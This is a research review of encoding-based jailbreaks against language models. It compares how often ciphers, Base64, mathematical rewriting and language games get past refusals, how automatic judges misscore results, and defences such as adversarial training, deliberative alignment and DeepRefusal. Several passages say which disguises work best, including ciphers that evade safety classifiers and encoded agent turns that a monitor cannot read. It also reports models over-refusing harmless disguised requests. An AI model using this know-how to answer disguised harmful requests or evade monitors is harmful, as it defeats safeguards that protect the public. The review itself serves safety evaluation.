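Leaving out models that can't read an encoding keeps misreading from affecting the success rate. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) did this in an April 2026 test with 150 harmful requests. None of its models could decode ROT13, so it reports no ROT13 results, and it dropped Llama 3.1 8B from the Base64 test for the same reason. Of the two remaining models, Qwen 2.5 14B gave harmful answers to 20.9% of the Base64 requests and Qwen 2.5 32B to 17.8%, counting any reply that StrongREJECT scored above 0.3 as harmful. Both are open models from 2024, so these rates are weak evidence about the strongest systems of late 2026.

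The closest thing to a standard test of more recent commercial models is a November 2026 rerun of SORRY-Bench by Latif, Dailey and colleagues, in *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*. They used the same 440 requests and the same kinds of alteration. The table gives the percentage of requests each model fulfilled, averaged over the four encodings and over the five styles of persuasion, such as presenting the request as a logical argument.

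| Model | Plain | Encoded | With persuasion |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 17.0 | 4.7 | 17.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 18.2 | 0.8 | 45.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 23.2 | 0.8 | 47.9 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 13.1 | 1.4 | 82.8 |

The scoring method alone could produce these low rates, which make the models look much safer when requests are encoded. Latif and colleagues assumed that a model would reply to an enciphered request in the same cipher, so they ran every reply to these requests through the reverse cipher before judging it. If a model decoded the request and answered in plain English, this step turned the answer into nonsense, and the judge recorded that the model had not fulfilled the request.

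Qwen 2.5 1.5B, in the last row, is a very small model that probably can't decode most of these ciphers, yet it scores about the same as the two Claude models. A rate near 1% could therefore mean that a model refused, couldn't read the request or answered in the wrong format. Latif and colleagues acknowledge that low rates under a cipher do not establish refusal.

Ciphers can still work on some recent models. Gemini 3 Flash and Claude 4 Sonnet gave more unsafe answers in Li and colleagues' cipher. Li and colleagues also used ordinary questions to check that the models could work in the cipher, a check that the benchmark results don't include.

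### Rewriting a request as mathematics

The most informative recent comparison is *Exposing LLM Safety Gaps Through Mathematical Encoding* (Zhang, Zandsalimy and Sushmita, May 2026), which tests the same requests under two kinds of mathematical disguise. The first kind adds notation by fixed rules. Two of these rule-based disguises split a request into six parts and present them as terms in a formula, and a third scatters ten mathematical symbols through the text. In the second kind, another language model rewrites the request as a problem in set theory, formal logic or quantum mechanics. A question about planting tulips would still contain the word "tulips" after a rule-based disguise, but a model's rewrite might turn it into a question about the members of a set.

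The study used 159 requests from HarmBench, a standard collection of harmful requests. The average attack success rate was 10.0% for plain requests, 11.0% for rule-based disguises and 46.3% for rewritten requests. The plain and rewritten averages cover eight models, but the rule-based average covers only GPT-4o mini, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 3 8B. The next table gives averages for those four models alone, calculated from the published results, and also includes JailbreakBench, a second collection of 100 requests.

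| Form of the request | HarmBench | JailbreakBench |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 8.0% | 5.8% |
| Rule-based disguise | 11.0% | 8.8% |
| Rewritten by a model | 56.2% | 64.2% |

Across the same models, rule-based disguises raise the average success rate by about three percentage points, while rewriting raises it by about 50. The three-point figure averages over models that reacted in opposite ways. When the request was written as a sum of six parts, the success rate on HarmBench rose from 12.6% to 30.2% for GPT-4o mini but fell from 10.7% to 1.3% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The odd format itself may have made Claude more likely to refuse, as spaced letters apparently did with Claude 3.5 Haiku.

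The gap probably exists because mechanical notation leaves the revealing words in the prompt. A model that can read around the symbols receives almost the same request, with its alarming vocabulary and harmful meaning intact. Rewriting removes that vocabulary and spreads the meaning over definitions and relations, so the harm becomes apparent only after the model has worked on the problem. The poems that Sorokoletova and colleagues tested probably worked similarly.

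This comparison supports the view that lightly changing the symbols in a request now does little to get it past refusal, and that recasting the problem does more. None of the rule-based disguises replaced the letters of a word, as a cipher does, so the comparison doesn't rule out the kind of effect that Li and colleagues found.

The two kinds of disguise also differed in length, format and accompanying instructions. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge most of these differences and say that the gap can't be attributed to the depth of rewriting alone. To check one kind of sensitivity, they included each disguised request twice in the same prompt. Across 56 comparisons, this changed the rate by less than half a percentage point on average. Some individual results changed much more, such as Llama 3 8B's rate for scattered symbols, which rose from 6.9% to 20.1%.

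Not all newer models refused more of the rewritten requests. GPT-5 answered 2.5% of the plain HarmBench requests (4 of 159). It answered 13.2% of those rewritten with quantum mechanics, 27.7% with set theory and 32.1% with formal logic. These rates are well below GPT-4o mini's 50% to 60%, although OpenAI also blocks some requests about biology and weapons before they reach GPT-5. On JailbreakBench, GPT-5 answered 5% of the plain requests and 25% to 52% of the rewritten ones. Google's models did not improve comparably. Gemini 3 Flash answered 59% to 67% of the rewritten HarmBench requests, compared with 50% to 65% for the older Gemini 2.0 Flash.

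A more serious reason to doubt all of these rates is that a language model, GPT-5 Nano, decided which replies were successful attacks, and nobody checked its decisions against human judgement. *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, September 2026), by the same three researchers and several others, examined a judge of this yes-or-no kind. The judge labelled 61% to 70% of replies to plain, harmless requests as successful jailbreaks. On harmful requests, it did little more than detect whether the model had refused. The researchers concluded that none of the attack success rates they had previously measured were fit to report.

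The September paper doesn't name the mathematical study in that statement, but the wording seems to include it. If the judge used in May had the same fault, it would have counted as harmful some replies that only solved the mathematical problem. That would inflate the rate for rewritten requests more than for plain ones, since a model that engages with a plain harmful request has usually done something harmful. The finding that rewriting makes refusal less common is therefore more reliable than the finding that about half of the replies were harmful.

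### Refusing to decipher and refusing to produce

A success rate also doesn't distinguish between two decisions. A model could object to an instruction after decoding it, or avoid writing harmful text whatever the instruction was. *Should LLM Safety Be More Than Refusing Harmful Instructions?* (Maskey, Dras and Naseem, 2025) measured the two separately by asking models only to decipher text. For each cipher, it used 100 harmful instructions, 100 openings of harmful answers and 78 harmless texts. A correct solution is an exact string, so a program can check it without a judge.

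If a model deciphers harmless text well and harmful text badly, its safety training is probably interfering. The table shows how often three models from 2024 recovered the exact text, averaged over Caesar, Atbash, Morse and Bacon's cipher. The models recovered almost no text exactly in Bacon's cipher, which lowers every average.

| Model | Harmless text | Harmful instructions | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|
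| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 71% | 46% | 51% |
| GPT-4o | 48% | 42% | 47% |
| GPT-4o mini | 36% | 19% | 18% |

Claude held back on both kinds of harmful text, slightly more on instructions, while GPT-4o hardly held back on either. The study also included Gemini 1.5 Pro and Mistral Large, but they could decipher too little for the comparison to be meaningful.

Claude seems to have held back in two different ways. With the Caesar cipher, it deciphered 99% of harmless texts exactly but only 64% of harmful instructions, and a measure of how many words and phrases it got right fell by the same amount. We would expect this if it refused outright about a third of the time. With Atbash, exact matches fell from 90% to 58%, but the word-and-phrase measure fell only from 98 to 89. There, it mostly deciphered the instruction and got a small part wrong. Maskey and colleagues observed models replacing a dangerous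 word with a similar harmless one, which would have this effect.

Maskey and colleagues regard refusing to decipher a harmful instruction as over-refusal, because a model can read an instruction without carrying it out. They would prefer the model to decode the text, recognise the harm and then take care with its output. An ordinary attack success rate would count the same refusal as a failed attack.

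The models were asked only to decipher the texts, not to carry out any requests in them, so these figures don't measure how often models answer harmful requests. The harmless texts also came from different sources and varied in length and style, which could explain part of the gap. GPT-4o, for example, deciphered harmless and harmful Morse code equally well, while GPT-4o mini deciphered harmful answers much less well than harmful instructions in the same code.

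### Different judges, different rates

Different judges can produce very different results for the same set of requests. Latif and colleagues used two automatic judges to score models' responses to the 440 plain SORRY-Bench requests. With SORRY-Bench's own judge, GPT-5.5's compliance rate was 17.0%, compared with 3.4% with a judge based on Claude Haiku 4.5. For Claude Opus 4.8, the figures were 23.2% and 5.5%. The ranking of the models also changed. The small Qwen 2.5 1.5B had a lower rate than GPT-5.5 with the first judge (13.1%) but a higher rate with the second (5.7%).

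The two judges probably apply different standards of harm. SORRY-Bench measures whether the reply substantially helps with the request, including requests that many people would consider mild. Other judges are inaccurate. Xie and colleagues compared automatic judges with human labels, using a score on which 100 means perfect agreement and zero means no more agreement than chance. A small model they had trained on human labels scored 81 and GPT-4o scored 79, but keyword matching scored only 37. Searching for "I'm sorry" misclassifies replies that apologise and then answer, as well as replies that neither refuse nor answer.

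Encoded requests produce many replies of this last kind, because a model that doesn't understand an enciphered message often repeats it. In the September paper, Zhang and colleagues told their refusal judge to count repetition as refusal. When they gave it 1,500 replies containing only the enciphered text, it classified every one as a refusal. Two other annotators independently examined a sample of the supposed refusals and labelled roughly half or more as repetition or irrelevance.

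### Harmless requests in the same disguise

Even a correctly measured refusal rate can mislead if a model refuses everything in a particular format. Zhang and colleagues tested four open models on 100 harmful requests and 100 harmless ones on matching topics, both in plain text and with Latin letters replaced by Cyrillic look-alikes. The table gives the percentage of requests each model refused.

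| Model | Plain, harmful | Plain, harmless | Disguised, harmful | Disguised, harmless |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 92 | 10 | 99 | 99 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 92 | 11 | 91 | 30 |
| Tülu 3 8B | 95 | 16 | 93 | 48 |
| Mistral 7B | 38 | 1 | 91 | 63 |

All four models refuse between 91% and 99% of disguised harmful requests, so they would look about equally safe in a test that used only those requests. Zhang and colleagues also test harmless requests and measure the harm gap, which is the refusal rate for harmful requests minus the rate for harmless ones. Llama's gap falls from 82 points in plain text to zero in disguise, meaning that it refuses disguised harmless requests as often as disguised harmful ones. Qwen keeps a gap of 61 points, so its refusals still depend largely on whether the request is harmful.

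Most of the loss for Llama came from a sentence, included with each disguised request, saying that the text was encoded. When the researchers kept that sentence but left the request in plain text, Llama refused 83% of the harmless requests. Qwen refused 12%, almost the same as without the sentence. The effect also varied with the disguise. With another set of look-alike characters, the bold letters used in mathematics, Llama refused 59% of harmful requests and 41% of harmless ones.

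Zhang and colleagues read eleven papers on attacks that transform the input and found only one that reported how often models rejected harmless requests in the same form. In that paper, one open model rejected up to 40% of those harmless requests.

### Tuned settings and repeated attempts

Many attacks have adjustable settings, and authors often report only the settings that worked best. Maple, Kumar and Tapwal (2026), in *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough*, argue that papers should report results for the whole range of settings. One attack they tested teaches a model a letter substitution through examples in the prompt. They ran it on Mistral 7B with 100 HarmBench requests and 36 settings, which varied how many letters the substitution left unchanged and how many examples the prompt included.

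The best setting succeeded on 81% of requests, but the average over all 36 was 15.9%. Maple and colleagues measure the difference as

(best − average) / best = (81 − 15.9) / 81 ≈ 0.80

A value of zero would mean that every setting worked equally well, and a value near one means that the best setting is far from typical. Another measure, union coverage, is the share of requests that succeed under at least one setting, which was 100% for Mistral. For Llama 3.1 8B, a harder target, the best setting reached 17%, the average was 2.7% and the union coverage was 43%.

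The 81% for Mistral 7B is a rate for plain text preceded by an example, because the best setting, by the paper's own definition, left all 26 letters unchanged. As with SelfCipher, the highest figure for a cipher attack comes from a version without a cipher. The 30 settings that changed letters averaged 6.0%, and the best of them reached 28%. Mistral 7B answers many harmful requests in plain text anyway, and a real cipher probably made them harder for it to read.

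Repeating an attempt raises a rate even if nothing about the attack changes, because models choose their words partly at random. Suppose a model answers a certain encoded request in 10% of attempts, and that each attempt is independent of the others. The chance of at least one answer in *n* attempts is

1 − (1 − 0.1)ⁿ

This gives 10% for one attempt, 41% for five and 65% for ten.

Real requests differ in how often the model answers them, which changes the result. Suppose that out of 100 requests, the model never answers 50 and answers each of the other 50 in 20% of attempts. A single attempt at each request still succeeds 10% of the time on average. After ten attempts at each, the model would on average have answered about 45 requests at least once, since 50 × (1 − 0.8¹⁰) ≈ 45, and no number of attempts could take the total above 50. Two studies could therefore correctly report 10% and 45%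 for the same model, cipher and requests. The mathematical study sent each disguised request once, so its rates are single-attempt rates, like the 10% here. Someone who tried all three kinds of rewriting on GPT-5 would succeed at least as often as with formal logic alone.

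## Do more capable models make encoding more useful to an attacker?

A more capable model can read more encodings, which gives an attacker more ways to disguise a request. It may also be better at recognising a disguised harmful request, which should lead it to refuse more often. GPT-3.5 was partly protected in 2023 because it could not read Base64. Later models lack that protection, and their better recognition makes up for the loss only if they refuse the harmful requests they recognise.

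A rough formula shows how much more often they would have to refuse. Let *d* be the chance that a model decodes a request and *r* the chance that it refuses a request it has decoded. Let *q* be the quality of its answer, as a share of what it would achieve on a plain question it was willing to answer. The value of the disguise to an attacker is then about

d × (1 − r) × q

Suppose a weak model decodes 20% of encoded requests, refuses 20% of those and answers the rest at 60% of its normal quality. The value of encoding to an attacker is then 0.2 × 0.8 × 0.6 ≈ 0.10. A stronger model that decodes 95% of requests and answers at 95% of its normal quality would have to refuse about 89% of what it decodes to reduce the value to the same level. These numbers are invented, and they understate the problem because the stronger model's normal quality is higher.

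### A band of difficulty

An encoding can be too easy or too hard to help an attacker. In *Endless Jailbreaks with Bijection Learning*, Huang, Li and Tang (2025) tested encodings of graded difficulty on models from 2024. The models mostly refused requests in the easiest encodings and gave repetitive nonsense or empty replies to those in the hardest. Harmful answers were most common at intermediate difficulty.

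In the Claude, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 families, the more capable a model was, the harder the encoding it was most vulnerable to. The strongest model in each family also had the highest peak attack success rate. Google's Gemini models were an exception, as they kept giving more harmful answers as the encoding became easier.

Huang and colleagues attribute the band to what they call computational overload. The model has to translate, compose an answer and judge whether the request is safe at the same time, and a hard translation leaves too little capacity for the judgement. In support, they found that scores on ordinary knowledge questions fell steadily as the encoding got harder. But a harder encoding also looks less like anything in safety training, so mismatched generalisation predicts much the same result. Overload can't be the whole explanation, because the Llama model that Li and colleagues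 trained became fluent in their cipher and still answered many harmful requests in it.

*Arbitrary Cipher Attacks Against Large Language Models Do Not Require Fine-Tuning* (Rivasseau, September 2026) reports a similar pattern in newer models. They refused requests in easy encodings but stopped refusing as the encoding got harder, at a difficulty that differed from model to model. Some older or smaller models from the same companies, including GPT-4.1 and Claude Haiku 4.5, replied with gibberish or vague fragments. Rivasseau concludes that only fairly capable models have this weakness. However, GPT-5.5 could hold a conversation in the encoding and still refused most harmful requests, although its refusals were longer than usual and offered more related information.

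Each of these results comes from five samples, so a rate of 80% means four answers out of five. Rivasseau also switched off the models' reasoning. With reasoning on, the models first wrote out the request in plain English, and the method no longer got past their refusals. Users cannot switch off reasoning in Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, and Rivasseau expects it and later Claude models to be mostly unaffected, but did not test them.

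Reasoning has not always helped models resist encoded requests. Nguyen, Zhao and colleagues (2025) found in *Three Minds, One Legend* that switching on reasoning in Claude 3.7 Sonnet may have helped against the simplest encodings, but the model's greatest vulnerability shifted to harder encodings and increased. In that test, reasoning had the same effect as greater capability. The two studies' results may differ because developers have since taught models to apply their safety training to what they write while reasoning, or because the studies used different encodings.

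*When "Competency" in Reasoning Opens the Door to Vulnerability* (Handa, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) found both opposing effects. When two models decoded an encoding about equally well, the larger one tended to be safer, but harder schemes that only GPT-4o could read reliably worked best against GPT-4o. The first result is some of the more direct evidence that more capable models are better at recognizing harmful requests, because it compares models that could both read the request. However, the test used only 50 requests. It also recorded harmful answers from models that had fully decoded almost none of the messages, so either the gist was enough for them or the automated judge was too lenient.

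### The jailbreak tax

An answer obtained through a cipher can also be wrong or useless, and a plain success rate may not show this. Souly, Lu and colleagues (*A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, 2024) became interested in the problem after trying to reproduce a published claim that translating requests into Scots Gaelic got past GPT-4's refusals 43% of the time. When they repeated an example the earlier paper had presented as a success, GPT-4 answered, but its full replies were vague and contained nothing anyone could act on.

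They built StrongREJECT, the scoring tool that Geh and colleagues later used, to catch such empty answers. Another language model reads the reply, decides whether it is a refusal, and rates how specific and how convincing it is. The score is

(1 − refused) × (specific + convincing) / 2

where *refused* is 1 for a refusal and 0 otherwise, and both ratings run from 0 to 1. A reply that does not refuse and gets 0.5 for being specific and 0.75 for being convincing scores 0.625. A refusal scores zero, and so does a willing reply with no content. Souly and colleagues compared several scoring methods with human ratings of 1,361 replies. Simply checking for the usual wording of a refusal overestimated harmfulness by 0.48 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1. StrongREJECT overestimated it by 0.01.

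The researchers suspected that other evaluation methods reported such high success rates because jailbreaks make models less capable. A bad answer from an ordinary chat model might reflect either reluctance or confusion, so they ran 37 jailbreaks in two settings where refusal should play no part. In one, they sent disguised harmful requests to Dolphin, an open model trained to have no safety behaviour. In the other, they applied the same disguises to harmless exam questions and gave them to GPT-4o. In both settings, the jailbreaks that did most to prevent refusals in ordinary models tended to lower the quality of the answers. From reading the replies, they also had the impression that unusual encodings were especially damaging.

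Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, gave this loss its name and measured it on questions with known answers. They trained or instructed models to refuse harmless biology and mathematics questions, used jailbreaks to get around the refusals, and marked the answers. They define the tax as

(normal accuracy − accuracy under the jailbreak) / normal accuracy

and count only the questions that the model did answer under the jailbreak. If a model normally gets 90% right and gets 63% right when jailbroken, the tax is 27/90, or 30%.

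The tax ranged from almost nothing to 92%, and an attack's success rate did not predict it. Some attacks got nearly every question answered but made many of the answers wrong. Nikolić and colleagues expected that larger models might lose less, but for most attacks the tax stayed about as high across Llama 3.1 models with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters. None of their eight attacks used a cipher; the closest was translation into Chinese, Serbian or Swahili.

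### How the loss changes with capability

In May 2026, Anthropic published a much larger test of encodings, *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026). The researchers applied 28 jailbreaks, 19 of them ciphers, to five sets of multiple-choice questions. Most of the jailbreaks came from outside testers who had developed them against real safeguards. The questions were harmless, and most were about biology because Anthropic is particularly concerned about biological weapons. The researchers tested five Claude models, from Haiku 4.5 to Opus 4.6, and ran Opus 4.6 a second time with its reasoning at maximum effort. They asked each question in ten ways and counted the way that scored best on each set, because an attacker would also try several.

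The table shows accuracy without a jailbreak, average accuracy across the jailbreaks, and the share of accuracy lost, calculated from the published scores.

| Questions | Haiku 4.5 | Loss | Opus 4.6, maximum thinking | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graduate-level science | 64.6% → 39.1% | 39.5% | 92.4% → 87.3% | 5.5% |
| Biosecurity knowledge | 82.2% → 55.1% | 33.0% | 89.9% → 87.8% | 2.3% |
| Virology | 47.9% → 32.7% | 31.7% | 71.9% → 67.4% | 6.3% |
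| Laboratory protocols | 53.7% → 37.5% | 30.2% | 66.7% → 66.7% | 0.0% |
| DNA cloning problems | 57.6% → 39.7% | 31.1% | 97.0% → 73.2% | 24.5% |
| Average | | 33.1% | | 7.7% |

Haiku lost about a third of its accuracy on every set. Opus lost very little except on the cloning problems, and without those its average loss would be 3.5%. The models in between fit the trend, with average losses of about 24% for Sonnet 4, 19% for Sonnet 4.5, 12% for Opus 4.5 and 11% for Opus 4.6 without the extra thinking.

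An attacker would probably care more about how good the answers are than about the percentage lost. Jailbroken Opus 4.6 with maximum thinking scored higher on all five sets than Sonnet 4.5 did with no jailbreak. So an attacker who could get past Opus 4.6's refusals would get better answers from it through a typical disguise than from Sonnet 4.5 in plain English.

Differences in decoding ability explain much of the trend. Zhu and colleagues examined three of the models' replies to the graduate-level science questions and found that decoding success correlated strongly with accuracy (r = 0.793). Opus 4.5 could read several ciphers that Haiku could not. Losses from ciphers fell gradually from one model to the next, whereas losses from other jailbreaks mostly dropped sharply between Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4 and then stayed low.

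The figures for Haiku probably understate how badly it handled the ciphers. In the researchers' worked example, the answer options are in plain text, so a model that can't read the question can still pick a plausible option. With four options, guessing gets 25% right. If we subtract that from the graduate-level science scores, Haiku lost 64% of its accuracy above guessing and Opus lost 8%. Refusals, however, could have made Haiku look worse than it was. Zhu and colleagues divided correct answers by all questions, while Nikolić and colleagues left refusals out, so if Haiku refused some harmless questions because the disguise looked suspicious, Zhu and colleagues' method would count those refusals as lost ability.

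The two studies' results seem to conflict on whether capability reduces the tax, but they tested different kinds of attack. In the study by Nikolić and colleagues, the attacks with the highest tax used a second model to rewrite the prompt repeatedly, for example by adding fictional scenarios or emotional appeals. These additions may distract a larger model as much as a smaller one. Anthropic's test used only fixed transformations, with no rewriting by a second model. A cipher is reversible, so a model that can decode it recovers the whole question. The part of the tax due to decoding therefore seems likely to shrink with capability, while the part due to a distracting prompt may not, but this is an inference because neither study included both kinds of attack.

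### Recall, reasoning and longer tasks

The loss also depended on the task. Zhu and colleagues estimated how much reasoning each set of questions required by comparing models' accuracy when they answered immediately and when they reasoned first, without any jailbreak. Reasoning added 1 percentage point on the biosecurity questions, which mainly test recall, and 25 points on the graduate-level science questions. Averaged over all models, jailbreaks reduced accuracy by 12.0% on the biosecurity questions and 21.8% on the science questions.

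This pattern was clear in the stronger models and absent in Haiku, whose performance fell by about the same amount on every set of questions. Haiku often failed to decode the question, and in those cases the amount of reasoning required made no difference. Stronger models usually decode the question, but small errors or the effort of working in code may still disrupt a long chain of reasoning. The researchers did not test this explanation, and they consider the pattern suggestive because there were only five sets of questions.

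Jailbreaks that added more tokens to the prompt also caused larger losses in answer quality, with a correlation of 0.69, while a measure of how unusual the text looked had no clear relationship with the loss. Unusual text can apparently weaken refusal, as the experiments with unusual token splits showed, but the amount of text to decode seems to affect answer quality more.

Losses were larger in a preliminary test of longer tasks. Zhu and colleagues gave biology research tasks to a version of Opus 4.6 without refusal training, running as an agent that could search the web and delegate work to other agents. When they encoded only the instructions, the agent decoded them once and did everything else in plain text, which a monitoring system could easily read. So they told it to use the encoding throughout. Across nine jailbreaks, five of them ciphers, its average score fell by 40%, compared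 with 8% to 15% for Opus 4.6 on the multiple-choice questions. Losses on individual jailbreaks ranged from 2% to 76%. Under the ciphers, the agent encoded only about 28% to 77% of its turns, so the test doesn't show how it would score if it encoded every turn.

### What a classifier changes

The comparison so far leaves out the separate classifiers that some companies run alongside their models. With a classifier, the value of a disguise has to be multiplied by the chance that the exchange gets past it. Zhu and colleagues measured this chance with 25 harmful biology prompts on the three Claude models with classifiers, and most ciphers almost never got through. The more complex ciphers evaded the classifier 52% to 92% of the time, but the model lost about a third of its capability when using them. One attack that did not use a cipher avoided this trade-off, with 92% to 100% evasion and a capability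 loss below 5%.

Even the evasion rates for complex ciphers may overstate how useful those ciphers are to an attacker. The rates count every exchange that the classifier did not block, whether or not the model gave a harmful answer. If a model misread a difficult cipher and wrote something irrelevant, the classifier would have been less likely to block the exchange, and an unblocked exchange would still count as evasion.

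The classifier therefore pushes attackers towards ciphers that the model itself handles poorly. This protection could weaken as models improve. If a future model can easily read a cipher that now reduces its capability by a third, and the classifier still can't recognise it, attackers will be able to avoid being blocked without losing much quality in the answers.

### Which effect is larger?

Greater capability currently seems to make encoding more useful to an attacker if the safeguards stay the same. The evidence that stronger models decode more and lose less performance is fairly good, although the most detailed measurements come from one company's models and harmless questions. The evidence that they refuse more of what they decode is weaker and less consistent. GPT-5.5 mostly kept refusing in an encoding it could use, but Gemini 3 Flash was much less safe than Claude 4 Sonnet in Li and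 colleagues' cipher, which both could use. Refusal seems to depend at least as much on how a developer trains and protects a model as on its capability.

The net effect also depends on the encoding. Current models can all read a request in a simple, well-known encoding, so greater capability adds little to *d*, and any improvement in refusal lowers the value of the disguise. A new model may be the first that can read a harder encoding, which then gains value for an attacker where it had none before, unless the model's refusals carry over to encoded requests. Those refusals are the only protection when someone runs an open model without a classifier.

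Zhu and colleagues recommend that developers stop counting on the jailbreak tax in safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to release. That seems right for questions a model can answer in a single reply. On long tasks the tax may still offer some protection, but developers would need to measure it again for each new model.

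## Can a model be trained to refuse what it decodes?

Developers can hardly stop a capable model from learning to read new encodings, so remedies that change the model itself aim to make it refuse harmful requests written in them. The most direct remedy is to add disguised harmful requests to the safety training data, each paired with a refusal.

### Training on particular disguises

In *Playing Language Game with LLMs Leads to Jailbreaking*, Peng, Long and colleagues (2024) tested how far such training carries over. They used language games, which alter words by rules that a practised reader can still follow. One game moves the first letter of each word to the end, so "tulip" becomes "ulipt". These games often got past the refusals of leading 2024 models, although Claude 3.5 Sonnet resisted familiar look-alike spellings much better than most of the less common games.

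The researchers then trained eight versions of Llama 3.1 70B, an open model, each to refuse harmful requests in a different one of eight invented games. They tested every version on all eight games. Each version answered at most 3% of harmful requests in the game it had been trained on, but the versions answered an average of 47% in the other seven.

The attack success rate for any given game hardly depended on which other game the model was trained on. For the game that worked best for attackers, the rate stayed between 68% and 75%. The clearest hint of transfer was between two similar games, one that inserts a character before the odd letters of a word and one that inserts it before the even letters. Training on either lowered the other's success rate by seven or eight percentage points more than training on an unrelated game did.

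A small change to a game got around the training. One version of the model answered only 2% of requests in the game it was trained to refuse, which inserts a fixed string between letters. When Peng and colleagues replaced that string with four others, the version answered 75% to 98%. The results don't include rates for the original model, so some of these variants may have worked better for attackers even before the training. Still, each version seems to have learned to react to one surface pattern instead of decoding the text and judging what it meant. If so, it may also have refused harmless questions in its own game, but the published results don't cover that.

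Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025), in *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, describe this as a general weakness of adversarial training, which means training a model on attacks. The aim is to minimise the average, over requests *x*, of

max over *t* in *T* of L(f(t(x)), y)

Here *f* is the model, *y* is the right response, and *L* measures how far the model's response is from *y*. *T* is the set of disguises used in training, and the maximum selects the one that works best against the model. Developers must choose *T* in advance, and attackers can keep inventing disguises outside it.

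Better general training may also help models refuse disguised requests. Zhang and colleagues tracked refusals in Tülu 3 8B, an open model whose developers published their training recipe and released a copy of the model after each stage. The model learns first from example answers, then from comparisons between better and worse answers, and finally from tasks whose answers a program can check. The recipe includes harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, to reduce over-refusal. The table gives the percentage of requests the model refused after each stage, with look-alike letters as the disguise.

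| Requests | Example answers | Comparisons | Checkable tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain, harmful | 100 | 96 | 96 |
| Plain, harmless | 45 | 17 | 16 |
| Disguised, harmful | 99 | 90 | 94 |
| Disguised, harmless | 79 | 61 | 48 |

The harm gap (the refusal rate on harmful requests minus the rate on harmless ones) rose by about 25 points in both plain and disguised text. The model therefore got better at telling disguised harmful requests from disguised harmless ones, but the gap was still about 34 points smaller in disguised text than in plain text, the same difference as after the first stage. A test with only harmful requests would have missed the improvement, because the refusal rate on them fell slightly, from 99% to 94%.

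### Reasoning about the decoded request

A reasoning model can write out the decoded request in its working text before it starts to answer. This avoids the problem of an ordinary chat model that decodes a word only midway through its answer, but the reasoning model still has to judge the decoded request.

OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) describes a way to train models to refuse harmful requests they decode, which OpenAI used for its o-series of reasoning models. Safety training usually gives a model examples of good responses and leaves it to infer the rules, whereas deliberative alignment teaches it the text of the rules. OpenAI starts with a reasoning model trained only to be helpful, gives it prompts with the relevant safety policy, and collects responses whose reasoning refers to that policy. A second model filters these responses. OpenAI then removes the policy from the prompts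 and trains the first model on the responses that pass, so that it learns to recall the policy without seeing it. Finally, OpenAI applies reinforcement learning, using scores from a reward model that can see the policy.

In OpenAI's main example, a user sends o1 a request enciphered with ROT13, asking for help with hiding payments from the police, and tells it to answer in plain text without printing the decoded message. In its reasoning, o1 decodes the message letter by letter and concludes that the user is trying to trick it, then refuses. The instruction not to print the decoded message doesn't stop o1 from refusing, because o1 can write the message out in its reasoning. The same instruction might have worked on an ordinary chat model, since GPT-4 in 2023 sometimes refused a Base64 request only after translating it.

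OpenAI reports that o1 was better than GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro at resisting jailbreaks while avoiding over-refusal. It also reports that o1 generalised well to situations unlike those in its training, but the announcement gives no rates for encoded requests.

A separate study gives some reason to expect such generalisation. *Safety Reasoning with Guidelines* found that training a model simply to refuse made it rely on superficial shortcuts. The Llama versions that refused one language game and answered in a near-identical one look like an extreme case of this. In the same paper, training a model to reason about every request, following written guidelines, made it significantly more robust to attacks not included in its training.

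Zaremba and colleagues at OpenAI tested whether longer reasoning makes a model harder to attack by varying how long o1-preview and o1-mini reasoned, without training either model on the attacks. In the simplest tests, the model had to solve a mathematics problem and ignore a marked passage in which an attacker tried to make it give a wrong answer, such as 42. In many of these tests, the attack success rate fell towards zero as the reasoning got longer.

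In some cases, though, a little extra reasoning initially helped the attacker. Zaremba and colleagues suggest that a model needs a minimum amount of computation to follow what the attacker wants. Similarly, moderate reasoning could plausibly be enough to decode a hard cipher but too little to judge the request properly. That might help explain why Nguyen and colleagues found Claude 3.7 Sonnet more vulnerable to hard encodings with reasoning switched on, while the newer models that Rivasseau tested wrote out the request and then refused. Neither study tested this explanation.

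Longer reasoning helped less when the policy was unclear about a harmful request. An attacking model could often find a wording the policy did not clearly forbid, and more reasoning did not reliably prevent this. Zaremba and colleagues think reasoning helps a model apply a rule it knows to an unusual case, but can't supply a missing rule or clarify a vague one. If that is right, reasoning should help most with encoded requests that would clearly break the rules in plain English, because only the encoding makes them hard to judge. Zaremba and colleagues also devised an attack meant to make the model think less, which could remove this protection.

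*Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025), a follow-up study that attacked models through images, found that extra reasoning helped more when the attacked input was closer to the training data. Reasoning could therefore be a weaker defence against strange encodings, which are far from most training data. However, decoding a request into English makes it familiar, and a model can't as easily convert an altered image into a familiar form.

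Reasoning doesn't guarantee refusal, even when the request is in plain English. Yong and Bach (2026), in *Self-Jailbreaking*, found that after training on harmless mathematics or code, reasoning models sometimes produced justifications for answering harmful requests, for example by assuming that the user had a good reason. Training an open model to solve puzzles could therefore make it better at decoding and worse at refusing. Safety training on the reasoning itself may not fully solve this. *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (2026) attributes unsafe behaviour in models with such training to the base model.

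### Making refusal harder to suppress

Other methods target the internal activity that produces refusals. HARC trains a model's harmfulness and refusal signals to rise together. Two related methods train the model to refuse even when a jailbreak suppresses its refusal signal.

*Beyond Surface Alignment* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduced DeepRefusal, the earlier of the two methods. During training, it removes the refusal direction at randomly chosen layers and tokens while still requiring the model to refuse. In some examples, the reply already begins with 20 to 25 tokens of a harmful answer, and the model must learn to switch to a refusal. This could help when a model decodes a disguised word only by writing it, as Claude 3.5 Haiku did. Across four families of open models and six attacks, DeepRefusal lowered attack success rates by about 95%.

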